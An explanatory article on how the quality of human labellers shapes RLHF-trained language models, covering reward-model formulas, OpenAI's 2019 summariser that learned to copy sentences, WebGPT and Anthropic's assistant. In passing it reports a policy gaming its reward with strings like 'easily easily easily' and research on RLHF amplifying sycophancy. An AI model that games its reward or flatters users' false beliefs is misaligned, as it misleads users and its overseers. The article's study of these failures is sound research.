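# Labeller quality in human feedback data: contractors, crowdsourcing and the effect on trained models

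## How labellers' judgements train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A developer pays people, called labellers, to read two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the best. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answers they picked. The model can also learn the labellers' mistakes. How well the method works depends partly on who the labellers are, what instructions they have, how they are paid and whether anyone checks their choices.

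Developers use the method because people can recognise good writing fairly easily, even though it is hard to define. Most readers can tell, for example, which of two summaries is more faithful. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts this among the main reasons that human feedback data work so well. After pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in large amounts of text, a model continues whatever text it receives. When Lambert gave one such model the opening of a sentence about the US president in 2006, it named George W. Bush and then went on to executive orders, a gambling law and facts about the calendar. A model that had also gone through RLHF and related stages answered in two sentences.

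RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train models to imitate example answers and use reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the result, such as mathematics. AI models supply many of the preference judgements that once came only from people. Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, although outsiders do not know what mix of human and machine judgements goes into the latest models.

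### One comparison, from the labeller to the model

In 2020 a team at OpenAI used the method to train models that summarise Reddit posts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, includes a post by a twenty-year-old man about to go on his first date. He and the girl will cycle to the beach, and he is nervous and wants advice. In one model's summary, he met the girl a few days ago and asks what to bring and what to do. Another model's summary leaves her out but includes the details that this is his first ever date, that he is cycling there and that he feels nervous and excited.

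Suppose a labeller reads the post and both summaries and picks the second. That choice is one comparison, a judgement of which of two or more outputs for the same prompt is best. The training data include the choice but not the reason for it. The labeller may have thought the nerves mattered more than the girl, or the second summary may just have looked fuller. The chosen summary may also be wrong. As Lambert points out, both outputs may be wrong, and the labeller still picks the less bad one.

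*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier project in which OpenAI tried asking labellers to score outputs out of ten. Two good labellers would use the scale differently, scores could bunch around 7 and 8, and labellers shifted their scoring as the model's outputs changed during training. The team switched to comparisons and showed four outputs at a time, so labellers had to read the prompt only once for each set.

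No budget would stretch to a labeller for every output a model writes in training. Researchers therefore use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts what labellers prefer. It usually starts as a copy of a language model, with a small added layer that outputs one number in place of the next word. It takes in a prompt and an output and returns a score. A formula that goes by the name of the Bradley-Terry model links the scores to the labellers' choices:

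P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here P is the probability that a labeller picks output A over output B, r_A and r_B are the scores of the two outputs, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The sigmoid function turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. P is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A's score is 1 higher, and 95% if it is 3 higher. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change P.

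The formula assumes that each output has a positive strength, and that A wins with a probability equal to its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is written as e raised to the output's score, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by A's strength gives the sigmoid of A's score minus B's.

To fit the reward model, researchers take each recorded comparison and compute a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores predicted the choice:

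loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The two scores belong to the output that the labeller chose and to the one that the labeller rejected, and log is the natural logarithm. If the reward model already scored the chosen summary one point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scored that summary one point lower, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model's internal numbers to bring down the average loss over all comparisons. (Both OpenAI papers print the logarithm without its minus sign; Lambert gives the form above.)

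Neither formula has a term for the labeller. The reward model is trained as if a thousand people's choices came from one slightly inconsistent person, and where people disagree, it learns a smaller gap between the scores.

The last step trains the language model itself, which at this stage has the name policy. The policy receives a new prompt and writes an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely in future. One such round is an episode. The quantity that training pushes up is not quite the raw score:

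R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

In this expression, x is the prompt, y is the output and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives to that output for that prompt, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave it. The researchers choose β, a positive number that sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the starting model. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when the two match. The training objective is therefore the average reward minus β times this divergence.

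The penalty keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model learned to score, and it discourages the policy from repeating one stock answer. When Ziegler and colleagues rewarded a policy for cheerful continuations of a story without applying the penalty, the policy produced meaningless strings that scored well, such as "easily easily easily".

### How a few labels steer millions of episodes

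The 2019 project used at most 60,000 labels to train its reward model and ran 2 million episodes to train each policy, or more than 33 episodes per label. Simpler tasks needed fewer labels. With 5,000 comparisons, Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue stories in a happier or more vivid style, and labellers preferred its continuations to the original model's in 88% and 86% of cases, respectively.

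A small number of comparisons can be enough because the reward model starts from a language model and only has to learn which features of a text are associated with being chosen. It can then score outputs that no human has read. It can also learn labellers' biases from the same small amount of data. If labellers slightly prefer longer summaries, length becomes one of the features that raise the score in every training episode.

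Optimisation then enlarges the lean. Ziegler and colleagues give the form of the policy that would satisfy the training objective perfectly:

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The ideal policy's probability for each output is proportional to the starting model's probability multiplied by e raised to the score divided by β. Because β is small, dividing by it magnifies small differences in score. In the 2019 project, β was 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

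Training can turn a slight preference among labellers into a near-constant habit of the model. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write summaries A and B, and labellers choose A over B 55% of the time. By the preference formula, this corresponds to a score lead of 0.2 for A. The ideal policy would then choose A over B about 88% of the time with β at 0.1, and 99.9% of the time with β at 0.03. The real runs will not have matched these figures, since Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their scores before training, and in a test with a known reward their policies still fell well short of the ideal after 2 million episodes. Training still pushes the model in the same direction, though.

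In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested this kind of amplification on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated belief even when the belief is false. For each question in which the user leaned towards a wrong answer, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer more sycophantic on prompts where the scores favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others.

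The experiment is good evidence that optimisation strengthens whichever way the reward leans. It is weaker evidence about where the lean came from, because Shapira and colleagues did not examine the labels behind those reward models. They rely there on a mathematical argument and on earlier findings that people tend to prefer answers matching a user's views. (Their β is the inverse of the one above, so in their formulas a larger β means stronger optimisation.)

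### Who does the labelling

A research team that wants comparisons can post the work on an open crowdsourcing platform, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers there pick up small tasks, usually for a fixed payment per task, and may never communicate with the team. The team can instead hire a labelling vendor, such as Scale AI or Surge AI, which recruits and manages the labellers and delivers the finished labels. Or it can use directly managed contractors, who are freelancers that the team itself trains, instructs and checks, even if another company handles the hiring.

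In practice these arrangements overlap. Ziegler and colleagues bought their labels from Scale AI, and sent it written instructions and examples they had labelled themselves. Scale taught the task to a small group of trusted labellers, then tested a larger group of freelancers against the answers on which the first group agreed. OpenAI was buying a vendor's service, but freelancers did much of the work. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues recruited labellers through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and through two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. But the researchers introduced the labellers to the task themselves, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. As far as quality is concerned, these labellers were directly managed contractors, whichever company had found them.

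### What makes a label good

Label quality can mean different things. It can mean that a labeller is consistent, and would make the same choice if shown the same comparison a week later. It can also mean that the labeller agrees with other people, which is usually measured by the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two people make the same choice. Or it can mean that the labeller judges what the researchers intended. For example, a labeller asked to pick the most accurate and useful summary would judge accuracy and usefulness rather than something easier to check.

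Labellers can be consistent and agree with one another but still judge quality poorly. This would happen if they all picked the longest summary every time. In the best-known case, from 2019, labellers favoured summaries that copied text from the source, and the model learned to copy.

The agreement rates from that project are suggestive too. When the task was to pick the best of four summaries of a Reddit post, where guessing would give 25%, two labellers agreed 46% of the time, while a labeller and one of the paper's authors agreed 38% of the time. The margins of error are 2 and 5 points, so the gap is not firm. (The body of the paper attaches the 46% to authors and labellers; the table in its appendix assigns it to pairs of labellers.)

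Two of the researchers agreed with each other only 61% of the time, even though they had designed the task. Ziegler and colleagues attribute this to the task. One summary may be accurate but miss an important point, while another covers everything but gets a detail wrong, and the person comparing them has to decide which fault is worse. Researchers may not fully agree among themselves about what they want labellers to prefer, and hiring labellers more carefully will not resolve that disagreement.

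When labels depart from what the researchers meant, the effect on the model depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Random errors, such as clicking on the wrong summary after a lapse in concentration, favour no particular kind of output. Over thousands of comparisons, they help long summaries about as often as short ones, so they add noise to the reward model's scores without biasing them, and more labels reduce the noise. Systematic errors repeatedly favour one kind of output. If labellers who should be judging accuracy keep choosing the summary with the more confident tone, the reward model learns to score confidence, and more labels from the same people would only make its scores match that preference more closely.

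Labellers' temporary states, as well as their fixed traits, may cause systematic errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long spells of stressful or distressing work could shift what labellers reward, and that people who work under the same conditions could shift in the same direction. They offer this as a hypothesis and report no experiment. If they are right, comparing labellers only with one another would miss the problem, because colleagues who had all shifted the same way would still agree.

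## The 2019 failure: labellers preferred copied text and the model learned to copy

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained a summarisation model on 60,000 choices by labellers. The model learned to build its summaries by copying whole sentences from the source. The labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but the researchers did not.

### How the labels reached the model

The starting model was a version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, with 774 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The team trained it separately on two datasets. One, TL;DR, pairs Reddit posts with the short summaries that the posters wrote themselves. The other pairs news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail with the highlights that the news sites printed alongside them.Because labellers chose among four summaries at a time, the loss needs a slightly wider formula than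 the one for pairs:

loss = −log [ e^(r_b) / (e^(r_0) + e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3)) ]

Here r_0 to r_3 are the reward model's scores for the four summaries, and r_b is the score of the one the labeller picked. The fraction is the probability the reward model assigns to the labeller's choice. If all four scores are equal, the fraction is 25% and the loss is 1.39. With two summaries, the two formulas are the same.

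Labels came in while the policy was training, an arrangement that goes by the name of online data collection. Its purpose was to keep the reward model up to date. A reward model that has seen only the starting model's summaries may misjudge those of a policy that has since changed, so the team kept sending labellers fresh summaries from the current policy. It trained the reward model before the run began and retrained it 19 times along the way. A schedule set how many labels the team needed before episode n:

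l(n) = N_0 + (N − N_0) · (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

N_0 is the number of labels available at the start, and N is the total for the run. By halfway through the two million episodes, the labellers had to have supplied three quarters of the remaining N - N_0 labels. If they fell behind, training paused.

Scale AI, the labelling vendor, therefore had to work fast. Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week*, a blog post from November 2019, gives the requirement as under 30 minutes per task at about 5,000 labels an hour. On most projects Scale put several people on each task, and it held finished batches back so that it could redo the work of anyone who turned out to be unreliable. Neither precaution fitted into half an hour. A single freelancer did each task, and the answer went straight to OpenAI. (The exception was a 5% sample that went to five labellers each, as a way of measuring agreement.)

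Scale relied instead on gold questions, which it calls benchmark tasks. These have known answers, and Scale mixed them into the ordinary work. Its staff usually wrote them, but for this project software turned a task into a benchmark if nearly all the trusted labellers agreed on it. Scale waited until it had enough benchmarks before opening the project to its wider workforce. Its software used freelancers' benchmark answers to estimate their reliability, gave them more benchmarks if their reliability seemed to drop, and removed those who did badly. Every day, Scale also had workers relabel a small sample that OpenAI's researchers had already labelled, and an alert went out if quality fell too low.

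The benchmarks over-represented easy cases because they required agreement. Scale accepted this because it wanted to remove people who were guessing or couldn't do the task, while leaving room for honest differences of taste. The benchmarks also all came from the starting model, and Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that they became distinguishable from real tasks as the policy changed. A freelancer who noticed could have taken care over the test items and rushed the rest.

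### What the model learned

One news article in the CNN/Daily Mail set is about Solar Impulse 2, an experimental plane whose crew hoped to fly around the world without fuel. The human-written reference mentions that the plane is stuck in China and that the project is meant to prove the power of renewable energy. The trained model's summary is copied from the article and covers the weather that grounded the plane and the stop in Chongqing, which was meant to be overnight but had lasted two and a half weeks. The summary is accurate and readable but leaves out the project's purpose.

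The model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a blog post that accompanied the paper, reports both the share of new sentences and an accuracy check. For the check, the researchers read 30 summaries per dataset from each model and counted those that made only claims the source supported.

| Who or what wrote the summaries | New sentences, TL;DR | New sentences, CNN/Daily Mail | Accurate, TL;DR | Accurate, CNN/Daily Mail |
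|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (the references) | 98.9% | 96.7% | – | – |
| Starting model | 96.3% | 91.7% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Model trained on labels | 29.0% | 2.5% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Model trained to imitate the references | 96.9% | 83.6% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Imitation first, then labels | 94.0% | 69.6% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The models that wrote their own sentences often got facts wrong, for example by swapping people's names or merging several sentences in a way that changed the meaning. The copying model rarely made such mistakes, because accurate sentences from an article are usually still accurate when copied.

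The model copied selectively. It opened with the first three words of the source on 28.3% of Reddit posts, but on only 0.2% of those that began with a filler word such as "hi" or "okay". Ziegler and colleagues therefore call the models "smart copiers". They add that the starting model also skipped such openings, so the labels may not have taught it to.

The team compared each pair of models on 1,024 posts or articles, with three labellers judging each one. Labellers preferred the copying model to the human-written references on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, and to the model that imitated the references on 97% and 80%. But they preferred lead-3, a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the source, to the copying model on 55% of posts and 60% of articles, and to the references on 97% and 89%.

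The people who judged these comparisons came from the same Scale workforce that had supplied the training labels. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of test "perilous". A high win rate is evidence that the policy produces text these labellers prefer, but not that their judgement is good.

ROUGE, a standard automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with its reference, ranked the models differently. Among the versions of GPT-2, the one trained first by imitation and then from labels had the best average score on both datasets, yet labellers preferred the copying model to that version on 80% of posts and 74% of articles. ROUGE is designed to reward resemblance to the references, so it can't show whether the labellers were right, but the disagreement makes their preference weaker evidence that the copying model was better.

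More labels did not reliably improve the model. The model trained on 60,000 labels beat the 15,000-label model on 79% of Reddit posts, but beat the 30,000-label model on only 40%. The researchers suspected noise, since results varied a good deal between training runs, which were expensive to repeat.

### Whether the labellers were wrong

The model may have learned to copy because copying was the easiest way to be accurate. The written instructions told labellers that a good summary is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own, and that a bad one includes information missing from the text. They did not mention copying. Four in five of the starting model's summaries contained something the source did not support. A labeller who saw one copied summary next to three with invented facts would have been right to pick the copy. The starting model already copied about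 4% of its sentences on Reddit posts and 8% on news articles, and training could have increased that share. If this is the full explanation, the fault was in the researchers' instructions, which the labellers followed.

Data from the 2020 follow-up project give this explanation some support. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often people comparing two summaries preferred the one that shared more text with the post. Labellers did so 58% of the time and the researchers themselves 62%, where chance would give 50%. The summaries came from a model trained to imitate Reddit users. When a model's own wording is unreliable, careful readers also tend to prefer the summary that stays closer to the source.

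Concern for accuracy does not explain why labellers rejected the reference summaries. OpenAI's researchers considered the references accurate and better than the copied text at conveying the overall message, so a labeller who penalised only inaccuracy would have had no reason to reject them. The researchers concluded that many labellers were ignoring quality and following a rule, which they worded as "if the summary copies, then select it."

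For news articles, this conclusion looks shakier now than it did in 2019. In 2020, labellers whom the researchers trained and supervised closely also preferred lead-3 to the reference summaries, by 6.23 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. Length explains part of the gap, because the lead-3 summaries were 50% longer, but lead-3 still scored slightly higher after a correction for length, at 5.68. Stiennon and colleagues reviewed 143 of these judgements and found 20 in which a labeller rated lead-3 at least three points higher. The reference left out a key point of the article in 13 of the 20, and included information that wasn't in the article in 10. News sites had written the references as highlights for readers who had already seen the headline, which the dataset omits. The researchers concluded that their labellers had judged reasonably.

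The 2019 labellers' choices on Reddit posts are harder to excuse. They preferred lead-3 to the posters' own summaries 97% of the time, whereas the labellers of 2020 rated simple copying methods poorly. The reference summaries may partly explain the difference. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens (words or parts of words) long, partly because very short ones were usually poor, so their references may have been better than those of 2019.

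### What the agreement rates reveal

After the project was over, Ziegler and colleagues checked agreement on both the sentiment task (picking the happiest continuation of a story) and the Reddit summaries. They sampled 100 comparisons that five labellers had each answered, and two of the authors answered the same comparisons. Each comparison had four options, and the table below gives the agreement rates.

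| Pair | Sentiment | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% |
| Two labellers | 38 ± 2% | 46 ± 2% |
| An author and a labeller | 44 ± 5% | 38 ± 5% |
| Two authors | 62 ± 5% | 61 ± 5% |

The paper's main text describes the 38% for sentiment and the 46% for TL;DR as agreement between authors and labellers rather than between pairs of labellers. The appendix table, which is the source of the figures above, is the better guide because it covers every kind of pair, gives margins of error and is accompanied by a description of the sampling.

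On both tasks, the labellers agreed with the authors far less often than the authors agreed with each other. Either careless work or a different idea of what makes a good answer could explain this. How often two labellers agreed with each other helps to distinguish these explanations.

Suppose labellers share the authors' standard but often fail to apply it. On a fraction q of comparisons they judge as an author would, and on the rest they guess. Two labellers would then agree less often than an author and a labeller, because both of them would have to be paying attention at the same time. Counting only the agreement above the 25% that guessing gives:

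author and labeller = q × (two authors)

two labellers = q² × (two authors)

On sentiment, the authors agree with each other 37 percentage points more often than chance, and with labellers 19 points more often than chance, so q is about 0.51. Two labellers should then agree about 35% of the time. They actually agree 38% of the time, so carelessness alone fits quite well. On the Reddit summaries, q is 0.36 and two labellers should agree only about 30% of the time, but they agree 46% of the time.

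The Reddit labellers evidently had something in common that the authors did not share. A common shortcut would explain this pattern, which guessing would not produce. The evidence is limited, though, because some comparisons are easier than others. If q varies between comparisons, the predicted rate of agreement between two labellers rises, but never above the rate between an author and a labeller. The argument therefore rests on the 8-point gap between the observed rates, 46% for two labellers and 38% for an author and a labeller, with margins of 2 and 5 points.

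The table also cannot show what the shortcut was, because the 100 comparisons used only the starting model's summaries, which rarely contained whole sentences from the post. The labellers may have been responding to partial copying or to length, or they may have honestly believed that accuracy matters much more than coverage.

### How the labels got past the checks

OpenAI attributes the shortcut to labellers wanting to work as fast as they can. Checking whether a summary's sentences appear in the post takes much less effort than judging whether the summary captures the post's point. OpenAI infers this explanation from the results and offers no timings or interviews to support it.

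Scale AI has better evidence from another task in the same project. Labellers had to choose the most vividly descriptive of four continuations of a story. A quality audit found that standards had slipped, and the average time per task had started to fall. The most descriptive option was very often the longest, so a labeller could choose the longest every time and still pass the benchmarks. Scale describes this strategy as "far more lucrative than acting honestly". It fixed the problem by adding benchmarks in which the longest option was wrong and giving them extra weight.

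In the same way, the summarisation benchmarks could have failed to detect labellers' preference for copied text. The trusted labellers had to agree on each benchmark answer, and they would have agreed most easily on summaries with no invented facts. If those summaries were often the closest to the source, a labeller who looked only for copied text would have scored well.

The team had also worried about simple strategies with the 1-to-10 scale it gave up. Scores bunched at 7 and 8, so a labeller who entered those numbers without reading would be close to the expected answer on most test items and would pass the filter. Picking blindly among four options succeeds only a quarter of the time, so the change made blind answering easy to detect. It did not address shortcuts that depend on a visible feature of the text, such as its length or its overlap with the source.

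The fast turnaround made this worse, because OpenAI might already have trained the reward model on a poor labeller's answers by the time Scale identified that person. Ziegler and colleagues report that they often noticed drops in quality only after a training run had ended, and that data quality was probably the limiting factor in their experiments. They still considered online collection necessary for their best summaries. Labellers preferred summaries from the policy trained with online collection to those from a policy trained only on labels for the starting model's output, on 64% of posts and 65% of articles.

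That comparison cannot show how much damage the speed did, because Scale worked to the same tight deadline for both policies. The team had expected to need fast labelling throughout. A slower schedule would have let Scale discard the work of people who failed the benchmarks, but Scale would still have missed a shortcut that passed them.

Ziegler and colleagues' remedy was to collect labels in large batches, so that researchers could check them before training resumed. They also suggested a less ambiguous task, in which labellers describe what is wrong with a summary or propose a correction. Two people who disagree about the worst fault may still agree that each has found a real one, which makes honest work easier to recognise.

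Labellers also could not stop a run that was going wrong. On the sentiment task, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever labellers liked least. The researchers had told labellers to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They proposed letting any labeller halt training, just as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can stop production by pulling a cord.

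### Vendor freelancers, not an open crowd

In its 2020 follow-up work, OpenAI wrote that the labellers on this project "often gave high ratings to summaries we thought were average", and that the quality of the trained models reflected this. "Ratings" is imprecise, because the main training data were choices among four summaries, and labellers can pick the best of four mediocre summaries without rating it highly. The remark fits the final tests better, where labellers preferred copied text to references that the researchers thought superior.

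The 2019 labels came from freelancers working for a vendor, Scale, which had screened them and kept testing them throughout. People often say instead that the labellers were anonymous workers on an open platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, possibly because OpenAI contrasted its new contractors with "crowdsourcing websites" in the same post. BNN Bloomberg (2019) described Scale that August as a San Francisco company with about 100 employees and contractors around the world who did its image labelling.

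For OpenAI, working through Scale was in some ways like using an open platform. OpenAI gave Scale instructions and about 100 worked examples for the Reddit and news summaries, and Scale's customers could not see how it vetted its workers or how much of their work it discarded. In 2020 the researchers began dealing with labellers directly, but they also began collecting labels in batches, used larger models and revised the training algorithm, so the improvement that followed cannot be credited to direct contact alone.

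## Choosing the labour pool: open crowds, vendors and contractors

In 2019 OpenAI had little direct contact with the people whose preferences its model learned, partly because it needed labels quickly. Research teams still face this trade-off, because the pools that can deliver labels fastest tend to be the ones whose workers the team knows least about.

On an open crowdsourcing platform, a team can post a batch of tasks and many workers can start at once. When the batch runs out, the workers move on and take what they have learned about the task with them. The team also has little reliable information about who the workers are. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which personal questions they would answer untruthfully, and 52% named age, 41.5% gender and 32.2% education. Although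 the survey was open only to workers with at least 100 completed tasks and a 97% approval rate, the researchers discarded 59 of the 207 responses as spam or incomplete.

A labelling vendor handles the recruiting and can find people with rare skills. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a set of test questions for reward models that handle images as well as text, Surge AI recruited experts in mathematics and in each of 30 academic subjects, at $250 an hour. Few research teams could do that themselves. But if the vendor also manages the labellers, the team has to send corrections through the vendor and may never see the work the vendor rejects.

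Directly managed contractors take longer to find, and there are usually fewer of them. But they may stay for months, and researchers can point out a habit, such as favouring long answers, and check whether it stops. OpenAI chose this arrangement for its 2020 summarisation project. Managing contractors takes up researchers' time, and when only a few people do most of the labelling, each person's tastes strongly influence the model.

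### WebGPT: few labellers and long tasks

For its next question-answering project, OpenAI used both freelancers it hired itself and labellers from a vendor. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to search the web through a text-only browser and write a paragraph-length answer with references. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Labellers answered some questions themselves in the same browser, which gave the models about 6,200 demonstrations to imitate. They also made about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of model-written answers.

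The researchers first hired freelancers from Upwork, then used Surge AI to expand. Ten Upwork contractors supplied about 25% of the data, and 46 people from Surge supplied about 75%. The five most productive labellers produced around half of the total. Demonstrations took about 15 minutes each and comparisons about 10, so the project needed roughly 5,100 hours of labelling. If the top five worked at the average speed, each of them put in around 500 hours, or three months of full-time work.

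Comparisons took so long because labellers had to assess factual claims. They judged whether each claim was supported by a reliable reference or by common knowledge, because Nakano and colleagues thought that judging whether it was true would be difficult and subjective. In the full procedure, a labeller read the first answer, rated the trustworthiness of its sources, and marked each claim for support and relevance. After doing the same for the second answer, the labeller compared the two on several specific points and then on overall usefulness.

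For most of the project, labellers had to complete the full procedure on only 10% of tasks. On the rest, they could skip everything except the final rating, which was the only part the researchers used in training. Training the reward model to predict some of the other information as well did not significantly improve its accuracy. If the extra steps helped, it was probably by making labellers check the claims before choosing.

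Candidates did a paid trial lasting a few hours, and the researchers checked their work by hand. The researchers also completed about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every labeller. They agreed with labellers 74% of the time, and labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Guessing between two answers would give 50%. (If one person called a pair equal and the other did not, the team counted half an agreement.)

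The two rates are almost the same, so they show no sign of a shared shortcut like the one suspected in 2019, although a bias that researchers and labellers had in common could not be detected this way. Both rates also combine all the labellers, so they don't show whether Surge's labellers were better or worse than the freelancers from Upwork.

The best system used the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, to generate 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Labellers preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. They preferred them to answers from the same model without this selection step 68% of the time, and this second figure is the closest measure of what the comparisons added.

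To compare the model's answers with the top-voted Reddit answers, Nakano and colleagues removed the references from the model's answers and hired new contractors who had not seen the detailed instructions. These contractors preferred the model's answers 69% of the time. This result is more convincing because the judges were new, which was not the case in the 2019 project.

### Anthropic's assistant: a good model from noisier labels

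Anthropic did much less checking and still trained a successful model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the model, a general chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. Labellers talked to a model about anything they liked. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one.

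The team first invited US-based Mechanical Turk workers with the "Masters" qualification, which Amazon gave to people with a long record of successful work. About 20 of these workers produced around 80% of the data. The team read their conversations and kept the workers who wrote well and varied their topics. It also hired people through Upwork after similarly light vetting.

This left about 30 "select" workers, roughly half from each platform. The Mechanical Turk half usually supplied 80–85% of the group's weekly comparisons. They took on more tasks, and their fixed pay per task gave them a reason to keep conversations short. A larger group of Masters workers mostly did the harmful-reply task.

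Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting discussions would also judge replies well, and writing was easy to spot-check. They did not remove anyone for disagreeing with the researchers, and they mostly let labellers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as good value for money as a smaller dataset with more checking.

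Agreement would also have been a poor filter for open-ended conversations. When labellers reviewed one another's work, those who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. Choosing between replies was harder in more sophisticated conversations. A strict agreement threshold could have removed some of the labellers whose conversations were most useful.

The researchers later measured their own agreement with the labellers on about 320 comparisons. Agreement averaged about 63%, which they called poor compared with that in OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project and in InstructGPT, its 2022 project on following instructions.

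Even so, the reward model learned much of what Anthropic wanted. On separate comparisons testing helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it chose the better answer 86% of the time, compared with a reported human average of 75%. Training also improved the large models' scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The labellers, again crowd workers, preferred the final assistant's responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, but Bai and colleagues advise caution about that result.

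The amount of data helps explain how labels with 63% agreement could train a good model. Anthropic collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness, while WebGPT's reward models trained on about 16,000. If errors are random, the number of labels needed for a given precision is inversely proportional to the square of their margin over chance. That margin is 13 points for Anthropic's labels, at 63% agreement, and 24 points for WebGPT's, at 74%, so about 3.4 of Anthropic's labels would give the same precision as one of WebGPT's. Anthropic had more than seven times as many. This is only a rough guide because it treats the researchers' choices as correct and ignores the differences between the two tasks.

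There is also direct but weak evidence that training averages out some of the labellers' individual mistakes. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the labellers did, but Bai and colleagues suspect that those 320 comparisons were an unrepresentative sample.

Averaging could not remove errors that many labellers made. The instructions warned them that the assistant invented websites, but they often preferred replies containing links that did not work. The reward model was also confidently wrong on three of the separate test comparisons, each time preferring a fluent but misleading answer to an admission of ignorance. In one, about how US presidential elections work, it strongly preferred an answer that put the number of electors at 270, the number needed to win. Anthropic's researchers had written that answer, and the reward model had trained only on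 text from models, so its unfamiliarity with human-written text may have contributed to the error.

The project is good evidence that a team need not filter its labellers by agreement, but weaker evidence for using an open crowd. Anthropic had also tried Mechanical Turk's general and international workers and found the quality considerably lower, although it relied on spot-checks rather than a systematic study. Researchers gave the select workers daily guidance and discussed difficult cases with them in a shared chat channel. Anthropic had found many of these workers on an open platform, but it treated them much more like directly managed contractors. It also did not train a model on a smaller, more carefully checked dataset, so stricter methods might have worked even better.

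Differences in the tasks seem likelier than education to explain why Anthropic's agreement rate was lower than WebGPT's. OpenAI gave its labellers references to check and an order of priorities, while Anthropic relied on its workers' intuition. Of the 28 select workers who answered a survey, 20 reported a college or graduate degree, and most of OpenAI's contractors had one too.

| Project | Who did the labelling | How the team hired them | Agreement with researchers | Outcome |
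|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summariser, 2019 | Freelancers | Through Scale AI | 38% on Reddit posts (guessing: 25%) | The model copied whole sentences, and labellers preferred it to the human references |
| WebGPT, 2021 | 56 contractors, five of whom supplied about half the data | 10 through Upwork, 46 through Surge AI | 74% (guessing: 50%) | Labellers preferred the best system to human demonstrators 56% of the time |
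| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | About 30 select workers, plus a larger group mainly for harmful replies | Through Upwork and Mechanical Turk | About 63% (guessing: 50%) | Labellers preferred the final model to professional writers about 57% of the time |

The table cannot isolate the effect of the labour pool, because the tasks differed and the later projects used models at least 60 times as large as the 2019 summariser.

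### Crowd workers and experts on the same items

A fairer comparison would have both groups judge the same answers, as in the public dataset MultiPref. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes it as containing 10,461 pairs of answers to 5,323 prompts, with two judgements of each pair from ordinary crowd workers and two from experts, defined as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. The 227 labellers rated helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and recorded the strength of their preference. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes data with the same arrangement, in which the four people worked independently.

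If two experts and two crowd workers label every item, researchers can measure how often experts agree with each other, how often crowd workers agree with each other, and how often the two groups agree. Comparing these rates, as in the 2019 comparison of labellers and authors, would help to distinguish random mistakes by crowd workers from a shortcut that they share.

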